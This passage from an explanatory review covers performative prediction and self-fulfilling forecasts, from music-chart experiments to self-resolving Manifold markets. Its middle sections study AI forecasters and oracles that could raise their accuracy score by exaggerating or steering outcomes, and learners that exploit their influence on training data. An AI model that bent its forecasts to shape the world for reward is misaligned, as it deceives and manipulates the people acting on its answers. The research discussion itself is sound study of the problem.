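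Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reads the same data more optimistically. The inversion swapped the counts of 24 pairs of songs, and in 20 of them it gave the lead to the song that people liked less when they saw no counts. In all 20 pairs, the less-liked song's share of the pair's downloads shrank afterwards. The song originally at the top recovered in both worlds. Among the later half of participants, it beat its replacement by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

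The two readings differ mainly over what would have happened if the experiment had gone on. Salganik and Watts count a false lead as self-fulfilling if it produces extra downloads. Van de Rijt asks whether the lead can last, which depends on the reaction function. He imagines an option that only 15 per cent of people would choose on their own, but that 95 per cent of the first people happen to pick. If later choosers end up halfway between their own preferences and the crowd, 55 per cent of the next group choose it. That is still a majority, but the option is now less popular, so a smaller share of the following group choose it. Because this reaction function has a slope of one half, its only fixed point is 15 per cent, and history can only delay the option's fall to that level.

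To see whether false leads disappear, he ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people recruited online. They made seven choices between pairs of pictures, songs, election candidates and other items. When people saw no counts, between 31 and 41 per cent chose the less attractive option, depending on the pair. He then displayed counts that began with about 93 per cent for this option. The more attractive option overcame the false lead in all seven pairs.

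Two of the seven did last in another version, in which people could choose only from options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. Many people in that version never had the chance to choose the better option. Van de Rijt concludes that when a worse option stays on top, the reason is usually a restriction like this rather than a strong urge to copy.

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, found that copying alone can keep a worse option in the lead. Many people care more about which option is ahead than about how far ahead it is, so the reaction function jumps at 50 per cent. Suppose that when two options are equally popular, 45 per cent of people choose the worse one and 55 per cent the better one. If an option is 20 points more likely to be chosen with a bare majority than with a bare minority, then 55 per cent choose the worse option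 once it is slightly ahead, and its lead grows. With a jump of 6 points, only 48 per cent choose it, and the lead disappears. In general, a worse option can keep its lead if the jump is larger than the gap in appeal, which is 10 points here. When the researchers reanalysed three earlier experiments, comparing the jump with the gap correctly predicted most cases in which a worse option kept its lead.

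Both accounts treat the quality of the options as given. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), participants created images by building on earlier ones. Those who could see each image's popularity preferred to build on popular images and made less disruptive changes, which reduced diversity and delayed improvements. A popularity chart can therefore affect which options exist as well as which one wins.

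### Do people reach the better equilibrium?

The experimental results conflict. Marimon and Sunder's economies settled near low inflation, which is better for savers because their money loses less value while the government raises the same revenue. But low inflation was also the only steady rate that was stable under learning, so we can't conclude that people chose it for its benefits. In the employment economy, both the good and the bad outcome were stable, and only one of the six groups paid according to their profits ended near the good outcome.

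A sunspot can also disrupt coordination. Arifovic and colleagues describe a two-strategy game by Beugnot and co-authors (2012) in which one equilibrium was better for everyone. Players coordinated on it when there was no signal. Coordination broke down once the experimenters introduced a sunspot, though players never settled on the worse equilibrium. In other experiments, players have settled on a worse equilibrium without a sunspot, including in simulated economies that stayed poor because too few people invested.

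Whether people lose by acting alone explains much of the conflict. Someone who ignores the chart and downloads a better song benefits whatever everyone else does, and each such download makes the chart a little more accurate. In the employment economy, a single firm that hires 16 workers while the others hire 6.25 earns 2 instead of 3.125, so its owner has a reason to hire fewer people even if they know that everyone would gain from higher employment.

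Bank runs resemble the employment economy in this respect. Van de Rijt expects most false leads to correct themselves but lists bank runs among the exceptions, because people may lose too much by departing from the majority.

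## The view that a trained predictor picks the answer that scores best

A single person forecasting in a group has little influence over which consistent answer the group reaches, because the others already have expectations. An AI system that many people consult has more influence. If its developers train it to be accurate, the training may favour forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict.

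### The argument from accuracy

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski presented the argument in a 2019 short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a forecasting system built for accuracy that ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists some of the problems the story raises. People act on the system's answers, so "if it says stocks will rise, they'll rise". The system also has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

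Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, had already described the problem in terms of rewards. An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. If it maximises a reward, it will choose its answers for their effects, as any other agent chooses its actions. They give the example of an oracle that names which of ten companies' shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is 1 if the named company comes first and 0 if it comes last. If investors buy whatever it names, the highest-scoring answer may be a small company whose price a few buyers can move, even if another company would have come first without the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions to ask are those where the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it.

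In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues extend the argument to large language models. They argue that even a predictor that maximises only the accuracy of its current answer has an incentive to find a fixed point that is likely and hard to disturb. In many cases, they add, an answer close to a fixed point but not on it would score even better.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about the world such answers would produce. Highly predictable worlds are not generally good, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". People would refuse to act on a forecast that led to an obvious catastrophe, but this only favours predictable futures that look good to their readers. Even an unwelcome forecast would sometimes come true. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, each shareholder does better by selling, although all of them would prefer the price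 to rise. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible that models will maximise accuracy, and dangerous if they do, but they do not assume that models generally will.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the term, distinguishes two standards for a good prediction. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q.

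- A forecast p* is performatively stable if p = p* gives the highest value of S(p, f(p*)).
- A forecast is performatively optimal if it gives the highest value of S(p, f(p)).

A stable forecast scores best on the outcomes it causes, with those outcomes held fixed. An optimal forecast scores better than every other forecast when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself cause. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

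Suppose a well-known forecaster announces the chance that a new film will make a profit, and a higher forecast draws a larger audience:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6).

The only fixed point is 60 per cent. The forecaster's reward is the quadratic score, which equals 1 minus twice the Brier penalty, so both rank forecasts in the same order. The table splits the penalty into the squared error and the uncertainty of the event.

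| Announced | True chance | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.0036 | 0.2464 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.520 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.532 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.536 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.532 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.520 |

The best-scoring forecast is 80 per cent, although the film's true chance of success is then only 68 per cent. Exaggerating makes success more certain, which raises the score by more than the lost accuracy lowers it. A forecast of 100 per cent scores exactly as well as one that matches the true chance.

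Small exaggerations add little to the penalty for error because that penalty depends on the square of the error. Moving the forecast from 60 to 61 per cent creates an error of 0.6 percentage points, which adds 0.000036 to the penalty. The same move reduces the uncertainty by 0.000816, more than twenty times as much.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and their formulas fit the film. If the reaction function is a straight line with slope s below one half, the optimal forecast is (1 − s)/(1 − 2s) times as far from 50 per cent as the fixed point is. For the film this factor is 3, so a fixed point of 60 per cent gives an optimal forecast of 80 per cent. With a slope of 0.1 the factor is only 1.125. With a slope of one half or more, the optimal forecast is 0 or 100 per cent.

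Under negative feedback, the optimal forecast is too cautious instead of too confident. If the film's slope were −0.4, the forecaster would do best by announcing about 58 per cent, which would raise the true chance to 61 per cent.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the same calculation shows that a newspaper maximising its score would make a run very likely. Honest forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent both score 0.82, and an honest 60 per cent scores 0.52. But the newspaper would score 0.892 by announcing that a run was certain, which would make one 94.6 per cent likely. Its best reassuring forecast, 3 per cent, would score about 0.844. Under the logarithmic score, announcing certainty is too risky, but the best forecast is still about 97 per cent, which would also make a run very likely.

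### How inaccurate the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring report is usually not a fixed point. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a damped reaction function that has only that fixed point and under which some other report scores higher. They also show that, under mild assumptions, if a smooth reaction function is chosen at random, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, apart from reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0. Other best-scoring reports can be fixed points only by coincidence, such as when the reaction function has a slope of zero exactly at the fixed point, or when the fixed point is exactly 50 per cent under the quadratic score.

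They then limit the size of the error. For two outcomes and the quadratic score, if the slope of f is never larger than s in either direction, the optimal report p satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ s × |p − ½|.

If s is also below 1, the distance from p to the fixed point is at most s/(1 − s) × |p − ½|. In the film example, the error of 12 points and the distance of 20 points both equal their limits. The logarithmic score has a tighter limit on the error, which for a slope of 0.4 is about 9 points, compared with 20 for the quadratic score. Under the logarithmic score, the film forecaster would announce about 73 per cent, and the true chance would be about 65 per cent.

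With only two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as anyone likes. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. For a strictly proper rule this is a curve that bends upwards, and the error in the best report is

p − f(p) = s × G′(p)/G″(p),

where s is the slope of f at p. The forecaster gains by steering where G is steep (G′) and loses by misreporting where G is strongly curved (G″). If G is the exponential e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so a large K makes the error small. For the film, K = 40 reduces it to one percentage point.

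Keeping the errors this small makes the rule's penalties very uneven. With K = 40, a small mistake lowers the expected score nearly 800 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such small errors has this defect, which gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks. An AI model trained with this rule might become much worse at forecasting events with a probability near one half. The rule also favours some fixed points over others. Since e^(Kp) rises with p, the bank forecaster would score best by announcing a probability very close to 90 per cent.

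With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given strength. The possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the honest score can be pictured as the height of a landscape above it. A forecaster can move sideways along a contour without changing height. For any such landscape, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a reaction function that moves the true probabilities uphill as the forecast moves sideways, so that the gain from the climb exceeds the penalty for the error. Forecasts of two outcomes lie along a line, which has no sideways direction, and this is why the exponential rule works there. For three outcomes and weak feedback, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the strength of the feedback.

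To estimate typical errors, they generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions with five outcomes and found the best report under the quadratic score for the 948 whose computations finished in time. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared errors across outcomes. The average was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. Stronger influence went with larger errors, but the position of the fixed point mattered more, and errors tended to be larger when it was far from equal probabilities. Randomly generated reaction functions may not resemble real audiences, so these figures show only that sizeable errors can occur without a contrived example.

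### Training that holds the outcome fixed

These results concern which report scores best and do not establish that training will find it. The opposing argument is that ordinary training never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would cause.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, improves a model by many small adjustments. Suppose a model's forecast is a single number p. It announces p, the outcome y turns out to be 1 or 0, and the training algorithm moves p in the direction that would have scored better for that y. Under the quadratic score this gives

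new p = p + η(y − p),

where η is a small step size. Since y is 1 with probability f(p), the average movement is η(f(p) − p). This is the rule of gradual correction that economists use to define E-stability, and it comes to rest only at fixed points.

The calculation treats y as if the forecast had no effect on it. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, because it blocks the part of the calculation that would trace that effect. In *Partial Agency*, Demski describes it as optimisation in one direction only, since training adjusts the forecast to match the world but doesn't optimise the forecast's influence on the world.

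When a film forecaster starts at 80 per cent, the film succeeds only 68 per cent of the time, so each adjustment lowers the forecast on average until it reaches 60. For the bank, if the adjustments are small, whether the model tends towards 10 or 90 per cent depends on where it starts, as it did for the newspaper that kept correcting itself.

Other algorithms do find the best-scoring answer. Policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, try different answers and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the film model announces about 60 per cent and sometimes tries 58 or 62. On average 58 scores 0.517 and 62 scores 0.523, so the algorithm shifts the forecast towards 62 and keeps raising it until it reaches 80. Q-learning, which estimates the average score of every possible answer and picks the highest, would also arrive at 80. Oesterheld and colleagues point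 out these differences between algorithms. Two models with the same scoring rule and the same audience can therefore learn different forecasts because their developers chose different algorithms.

A similar distinction applies to a model that reasons its way to an answer. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a game in which one player picks a forecast to match a belief about the world, while the other revises the belief to match the forecast. If both move at once, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the revision, it instead picks the forecast that scores best.

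### When retraining converges

Many organisations retrain a model from scratch whenever enough new data has arrived. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a condition under which this process reaches a stable point:

ε < γ/β.

Here ε, the sensitivity of the data, is the largest shift that a one-unit change in the model can cause. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and γ is its minimum curvature with respect to the model's parameters. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the condition makes retraining damped, as Banach's theorem requires.

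For a single probability and squared error, β and γ are equal, and the condition requires only that the slope of f stay between −1 and 1. The film model meets it easily. Retraining from a starting forecast of 80 per cent gives 68, then 63.2, then 61.3.

If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to settle however weak the feedback is. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the data is a single number y = εθ, and the loss is y × θ. If θ is 1, then y is slightly positive, and the lowest loss comes from θ = −1. That makes y slightly negative, so the next model is θ = 1, and retraining keeps alternating between 1 and −1. It reaches the stable point, θ = 0, only if it starts there.

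They prove similar results for gradient descent and for models that learn from limited samples, which end up close to the stable point instead of exactly on it. They also show that stable and optimal models can't be far apart if the feedback is weak. This guarantee is often loose. For the film, it allows a gap of 80 percentage points when the real gap is 20.

Neural networks do not satisfy the original condition, because their loss is not a bowl-shaped function of their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives a condition that requires curvature only in the network's predictions. Networks that meet it converge to a stable set of predictions, or close to one. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) trained models on data from several earlier rounds as well as the latest. This worked for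 a broader class of problems and converged faster in their tests. Averaging past prices similarly stabilizes a farming market with steep negative feedback. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) proves that retraining converges when each round trains for the worst data distribution near the observed one.

All these methods look for stable points. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why the optimal point is usually much harder to find. A developer can check that a model is stable by deploying it and seeing whether retraining would change it. But to check that the model is optimal, the developer has to know how every other possible model would have performed on the data that its own deployment would have caused. This difficulty gives some protection against steering, at least where trying each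 new model is slow or expensive.

A stable forecast may still be a poor one. Perdomo proves that his randomised forecasts are stable relative to a chosen class of prediction rules, meaning that no rule in the class would have had a smaller expected squared error on the outcomes the forecasts caused. But he also constructs a case where the error of such forecasts is at least as large as every rule in the class would have had if it had been used instead and had influenced the outcomes itself. For example, if an event's probability always equalled the forecast, a forecast of 50 per cent would be stable but have the largest expected error, while forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent would never be wrong.

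### Learners with a chance to cheat

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners would use their influence when they could but were not meant to. The researchers built small problems in which a learner could improve in two ways, one of which was to change the data.

In their prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the right answer is always zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore get a better score later by doing worse now. Ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

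The result changed when the experimenters added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Gradient descent still adjusted each learner without regard to its influence on the data, but learners that happened to make the data easier scored better, so the selection step copied them. This happened more often with large populations and frequent selection.

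Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The experimenters set the agent to count only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation instead. Simple Q-learning also did in three of five runs, with the agent cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, even though it had no selection step and no reward for planning ahead. This happened because an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it sees good results after cooperating and overestimates the value of cooperation.

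Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which articles its users will click. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate and improved them faster, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. These larger changes appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that less accurate learners could not exploit their influence on users.

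These learners were tiny compared with current language models, and the experimenters designed the problems to make influence easy to use. The experiments are good evidence that an incentive can stay hidden from one part of a training process and still affect another part, but they tell us little about how often this happens in practice.

### How current forecasters are trained

Developers of AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026 have often trained language models on questions that are already resolved. They give the model only information from before the answer was known, score its forecast against the real outcome, and adjust the model by reinforcement learning. This saves months of waiting. It also removes any feedback from the forecast to the outcome, because the model's answer cannot change an event that is already over.

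When f is flat, the stable forecast and the optimal forecast are both the true probability. A policy gradient method that would find the 80 per cent forecast for the film cannot improve its expected score on these questions by forecasting anything else. For the same reason, good performance on resolved questions does not show what the model will do when people act on its answers.

Hubinger and colleagues make this point about language models trained on historical text. Training does not reward a model for considering its own influence, nor does it penalise the model for doing so, because the data contains no cases where its forecast should have changed the outcome but did not. The text does contain people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and a model may learn to imitate them. Hubinger and colleagues think the result depends on how the model generalises, which its training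 score does not determine.

Demski's story prompted a debate about this question. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, John Maxwell (2019) argued that a predictor need not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include a famous forecasting machine without equating that machine with the predictor's own calculation. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, he accepted that this might not prevent such prophecies, because even a vague belief that there is a machine whose forecasts tend to come true could lead a predictor to give self-fulfilling answers.

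After a predictor is released, its forecasts can affect the data used to train the next one. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then enters the data for the next model. Suppose 30 per cent of a group of patients would die with full treatment and 95 per cent without it, and doctors withdraw it when the forecast is above 50 per cent. Forecasts of 30 and 95 per cent are then both fixed points. If the first model mistakenly estimates 55 per cent, doctors withdraw treatment, and the retrained model forecasts 95 per cent, as does every later one. The higher forecast also has the better quadratic score, 0.905 compared with 0.58. So retraining may reach the deadlier forecast by accident, whereas a method that maximised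 the score would select it. Both forecasts match the death rates they lead to, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the one that saves lives.

Reinforcement learning on live questions would create a more direct incentive. If the model's published forecasts affected the outcomes that determined its reward, the model could learn to exaggerate through a policy gradient method, even if the developer changed only the source of the questions and kept the same algorithm and scoring rule.

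Choosing between versions of a model could have the same effect, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' populations. Suppose a developer releases two forecasters on separate sets of questions like the film, and one always announces an honest 60 per cent and the other an exaggerated 80. The exaggerating version has the better average score, so the developer keeps it. The difference is small, so each version would need about 5,500 independent questions before the difference was twice its standard error. If both versions forecast the same films and the public saw only the honest forecasts, the exaggerating version would lose its advantage because it would no longer influence the audience.

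The incentive also depends on how closely people follow the forecaster. If the slope for the film were 0.01 instead of 0.4, the best-scoring forecast would be 60.1 per cent, and its advantage over a forecast of 60 would be too small for most training processes to detect.

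## Do betting markets about themselves reach a consistent price?

A bettor who can help decide the outcome of a bet is like a trained predictor that gains by influencing events. Some markets pay out based on their own price or on what their traders do, so anyone with enough money can try to make a bet come true. Many of these self-referential markets have run on Manifold, a site where users write most of the questions and decide the answers. They bet in a play currency called mana, which cost $1 per 100 in 2023. Winners could donate mana to charity at the same rate but could not turn it back into dollars.

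### Three contracts and their fixed points

The rule for settling a contract determines its reaction function. Here p is the closing price as a fraction of the maximum payout.

| The contract pays | Reaction function | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| its own closing price | f(p) = p | every price |
| 1 if it closes above 50%, otherwise 0 | 0 up to 50%, then 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 if it closes below 50%, otherwise 0 | 1 below 50%, then 0 | none |

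The contract that pays its own closing price has a slope of exactly 1, slightly higher than the slope in the Amsterdam asset markets. The contract that pays out if its price closes below 50 per cent has the same shape as the Covid outbreak example.

Fixed-point analysis leaves out what the last trader can gain. On Manifold, people trade with an automated market maker, and *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes its basic rule. The market maker holds y YES shares and n NO shares, and the price of YES is n/(n + y). When someone spends x mana on YES, the market maker adds x shares of each kind to its holdings, then gives the trader enough YES shares to return the product of the two holdings to its previous value.

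Suppose the market maker holds 1,000 YES shares and 1,000 NO shares, so the price is 50 per cent. Buying YES until the price reaches 60 per cent costs 225 mana and yields 408 shares. If the bet is about an outside event with a true chance of 50 per cent, those shares are worth 204 mana on average, and the buyer loses 21. But if the contract pays its own closing price and nobody trades afterwards, the shares pay 245 mana and the buyer gains 20. Pushing the price to 90 per cent would cost 2,000 mana and return 2,400. Any closing price would match the payout, but the last trader has a reason to push it towards an extreme.

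The contract that pays if its price is above 50 per cent is also vulnerable to a last-minute attack. The fixed point at 1 withstands small trades, but at a price of 99 per cent, someone trading against the same market maker could spend about 900 mana on NO shares, push the price just below 50 per cent, and collect about 9,850. The closer the price is to 100 per cent, the cheaper the NO shares are and the more a successful attack earns.

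If a contract pays out only when its own price is below 50 per cent, traders push the price towards 50 per cent, as they do in the logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues. In a market of Manifold's size, however, 20 mana would then be enough to move the price from 49.5 to 50.5 per cent and switch the whole payout, so the result would depend on who traded last.

Keeping the closing time secret removes the advantage of trading last. An attacker must then hold the price in place for as long as the market might run, while others trade against it.

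### Examples on Manifold

Nobody seems to have systematically collected such markets from Manifold, the forecasting site Metaculus or elsewhere, so there are no figures for how often each kind closes at a fixed point. The evidence consists of individual cases and the experience of people who run the markets.

The user-written Manifold topic page *Self-resolving* advises against settling a market at its own price and reports that many experiments have shown why. Traders in an ordinary market profit by being right about the question, but when a market settles at its own closing price, nothing ties that price to the question. The page favors settling by a poll, or checking the real answer with some small probability and cancelling the bets otherwise.

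Some markets combine a small chance of a real answer with settlement at the closing price. Suppose the right answer is 70 per cent and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will check. At a closing price of p, a share is then worth

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95p

on average. The only fixed point is 70 per cent, so even a small chance of checking removes all the wrong answers in theory. But the slope is 0.95, about the same as in the Amsterdam asset markets, where wrong prices lasted for dozens of periods. Someone who buys at 40 per cent gains only 1.5 per cent of the maximum payout if the price stays there. Cancelling unchecked bets gives the same small reward for correcting the price, and it also takes away the profit from pushing the price at the last minute.

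A market can also depend on another market's price. The dataset *manifold baseline curated v0* includes one on whether Manifold's market on Joe Biden becoming the 2024 Democratic nominee would be "mostly" above 90 per cent on 22 May 2023, which resolved NO. A trader could in principle have moved the nominee market's price at a loss to win more in the other market, but a brief jump would not have been enough because of the word "mostly".

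The outcomes of other markets depend on trading itself. Accrue's *Manifold Markets*, a listing of the site's largest markets, includes one on whether its own trading volume would exceed 10 million mana. Its price reached 100 per cent and its volume 10 million, with only 77 traders. That is about 130,000 mana per trader, compared with about 9,000 in the site's biggest market on the 2024 presidential election. Nobody could reduce the volume, and the same mana could change hands repeatedly, so YES holders could keep trading until they won.

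### Whales vs. Minnows

In 2023 the Manifold user Isaac King created "Whales vs. Minnows", a market that would resolve YES if traders held at least 10,000 times as many YES shares as there were traders holding NO. The whales, a few people with a lot to spend, could win by buying YES shares, while the minnows could win by persuading more people to hold NO, however little each of them bet. The market closed at a random time, so neither side could save its effort for the final minute.

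Both sides tried to bring about the result they had bet on. The minnows recruited, the whales bought, and people committed roughly $30,000 in all. Accrue lists 1,366 traders, a volume of about 6.3 million mana and a last price of 8 per cent. The minnows won, and Manifold later gave refunds.

The rule favoured recruiting because each new NO holder had to make only a small bet, while the whales had to hold another 10,000 YES shares for each one. Against 1,000 minnows, they needed 10 million shares. At a price of 50 per cent, 10,000 shares would cost at least 5,000 mana, or $50, and buying them would push the price up further.

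The whales also had a reason to keep spending when they were behind. Suppose they already held 9 million of those 10 million shares. Buying the last million would make their entire holding pay out, and without it all 9 million would be worthless. The money already spent was gone either way, so it could be rational to pay far more for the last million shares than those shares would return. The minnows could then recruit again, and the whales would face the same choice with more at stake.

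Each whale would also have preferred the others to pay, because a purchase that tipped the balance would benefit everyone holding YES. The minnows had the same problem with recruiting, but it was so easy that one enthusiastic minnow could do a lot of it.

In the small-trader theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues, a market's forecast is nearly accurate because no trader can affect the outcome much. In this market, a single large trader might have closed the gap between the two sides. The outcome also depended on who held which shares, so the same price could accompany either a YES or a NO. A price of 8 per cent was a forecast of how much more the two sides would spend and recruit. Refunds make such forecasts less reliable in future markets, since traders who expect their money back have less reason to stop spending.

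### Taking the question at face value

Most people who want self-resolving markets want to answer a question nobody can check, such as whether Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 US election without Russian interference. They hope traders will bet on the question anyway.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, give a reason why these markets might reach a consistent price. Each trader wants to match the others, and the question is the only thing they can all be sure the others have seen, so they may adopt a convention of answering it honestly. The wording of the question would then coordinate traders as the shared announcements did in the laboratory economies, although the question is about something real.

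In one test, four students and two professionals traded in pairs of otherwise identical markets. An outside event settled one market in each pair. The other settled at its own closing price, and the traders did not know when it would close. Trading was very similar in both, though six people are too few for a statistical test. In a follow-up experiment described in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij found that such pairs moved together much more closely than markets paired at random, and that the two types were practically equal in accuracy.

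The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a self-resolving market as a bubble with no fundamental value, and rejects one piece of apparent evidence in favour of such markets. In 2019, researchers ran markets on whether scientific results would replicate, and the prices predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had believed they were betting on the replications, so their success doesn't show how people bet when they know the final price will determine their payout.

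Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reply to the general worry by pointing to the stock market, where people earn money from price changes but still pay attention to companies' profits. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a share gives its owner a claim on those profits, while a self-resolving contract gives a claim only on its own price.

The laboratory results and the warnings from Manifold are compatible. Answering honestly is one consistent way to trade, and people seem to do it when nobody has a strong reason not to. But once somebody pushes the price elsewhere and others expect it to stay there, the payouts give traders no incentive to return to honest answers.

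### How long an artificial price lasts

Manipulation may not matter much if prices recover from it quickly, as they did in one test at horse races. In 1998 the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought YES shares in the first group until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, bought NO shares in the second until it had fallen by 5, and did nothing in the third. The questions covered elections, wars, AI, sport and other outside events. Every market had at least 10 traders when they bet.

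| Time since the bet | Gap between the YES and NO groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. The markets that went up and those that went down were chosen at random, so news about the questions can't plausibly explain the gap.

The recovery was quickest at first and depended on the market. The table gives the gap after a week.

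| Feature of the market | With more of it | With less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 points (yes) | 7.7 points (no) |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5 per cent level, but all three differences were in the direction the model predicts. Traders who can look up a forecast on Metaculus have less need to learn from Manifold's price.

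In the model, traders disagree about the event and have limited money. In a simulation with 11 traders, when the price is pushed from 50 to 55 per cent, only about 40 per cent of that increase is reversed, because traders who think the price is too high won't risk everything to correct it. With more traders, there is more money available to correct the price, so more of the increase is reversed. If traders also revise their beliefs towards the price, less of it is reversed, and if they adopt the price as their belief, none of it is.

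That last case is the worrying one for self-resolving markets, because a trader who cares only about the closing price has good reason to treat the current price as a guide. In the experiment, outside events would eventually settle the bets, so traders had a reason to correct mistakes, but the correction was still slow.

Play money does not fully explain the slow recovery. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, pushing each price by 4 points with trades that cost $15.72 on average. Prices recovered somewhat faster, perhaps because these markets were more active, but prices in the YES group stayed above those in the NO group on all six days with complete data. Markets with millions of dollars at stake might behave differently. Pushing a price there would cost far more, but so would undoing the push, and traders might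 read such a large bet as a sign of private information.

### Using later forecasters as the anchor

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a design that replaces the missing answer with a better-informed forecast. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small probability α. The last forecast, r, then serves as the answer for nearly everyone else. Someone who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

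r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

A forecaster who moves the forecast from 50 to 60 per cent earns about 0.061 if the last forecast is 70 per cent, and loses about the same if it is 40 per cent. The final k forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

The flat fee addresses an incentive to mislead. Two forecasts that agree near certainty score better than two that agree near even odds, so a forecaster might exaggerate, hoping the next person will believe it and close the market with an extreme forecast. If at least k people with their own information forecast between the exaggerator and the last person, what they know outweighs the exaggeration. Because the market closes at random, nobody knows in advance who will be last.

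The number k depends on how accurate the clues are. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a forecaster can expect to shift the last forecast away from their own honest belief. The limit shrinks by a constant factor with each additional clue. It falls below one percentage point with 21 later forecasters if each clue is right 80 per cent of the time, and with 149 if each is right 60 per cent of the time.

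With k = 21 and a closing probability of 1 in 121, the market would receive 121 forecasts on average. Each forecaster would have a 16 per cent chance of being among the last 21 and receiving the flat fee regardless of their forecast.

Under these rules, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof makes strong assumptions about the forecasters:

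- They start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly and know this about one another.
- Each has a clue that is at least slightly informative.
- Once the true answer is given, one person's clue says nothing further about another's.

The last assumption fails if all the forecasters have read the same newspaper. The model also leaves out people with an outside reason to distort the result. If one forecaster in ten had such a reason, the last forecast would have about a one in ten chance of coming from one of them. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several reference forecasts, which would reduce the damage from any single forecast.

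Honest forecasting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone repeating the opening forecast of 50 per cent. Nobody would then improve on the previous forecast, so nobody would earn anything from the score, which Srinivasan and colleagues think makes this outcome less plausible. However, a lone forecaster who moved to 60 per cent while the others stayed at 50 would lose about 0.02. As in the employment economy, forecasters would gain by moving together but lose by moving alone. The researchers name real-world tests of the design as the most important next step.

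### Disputes settled by vote

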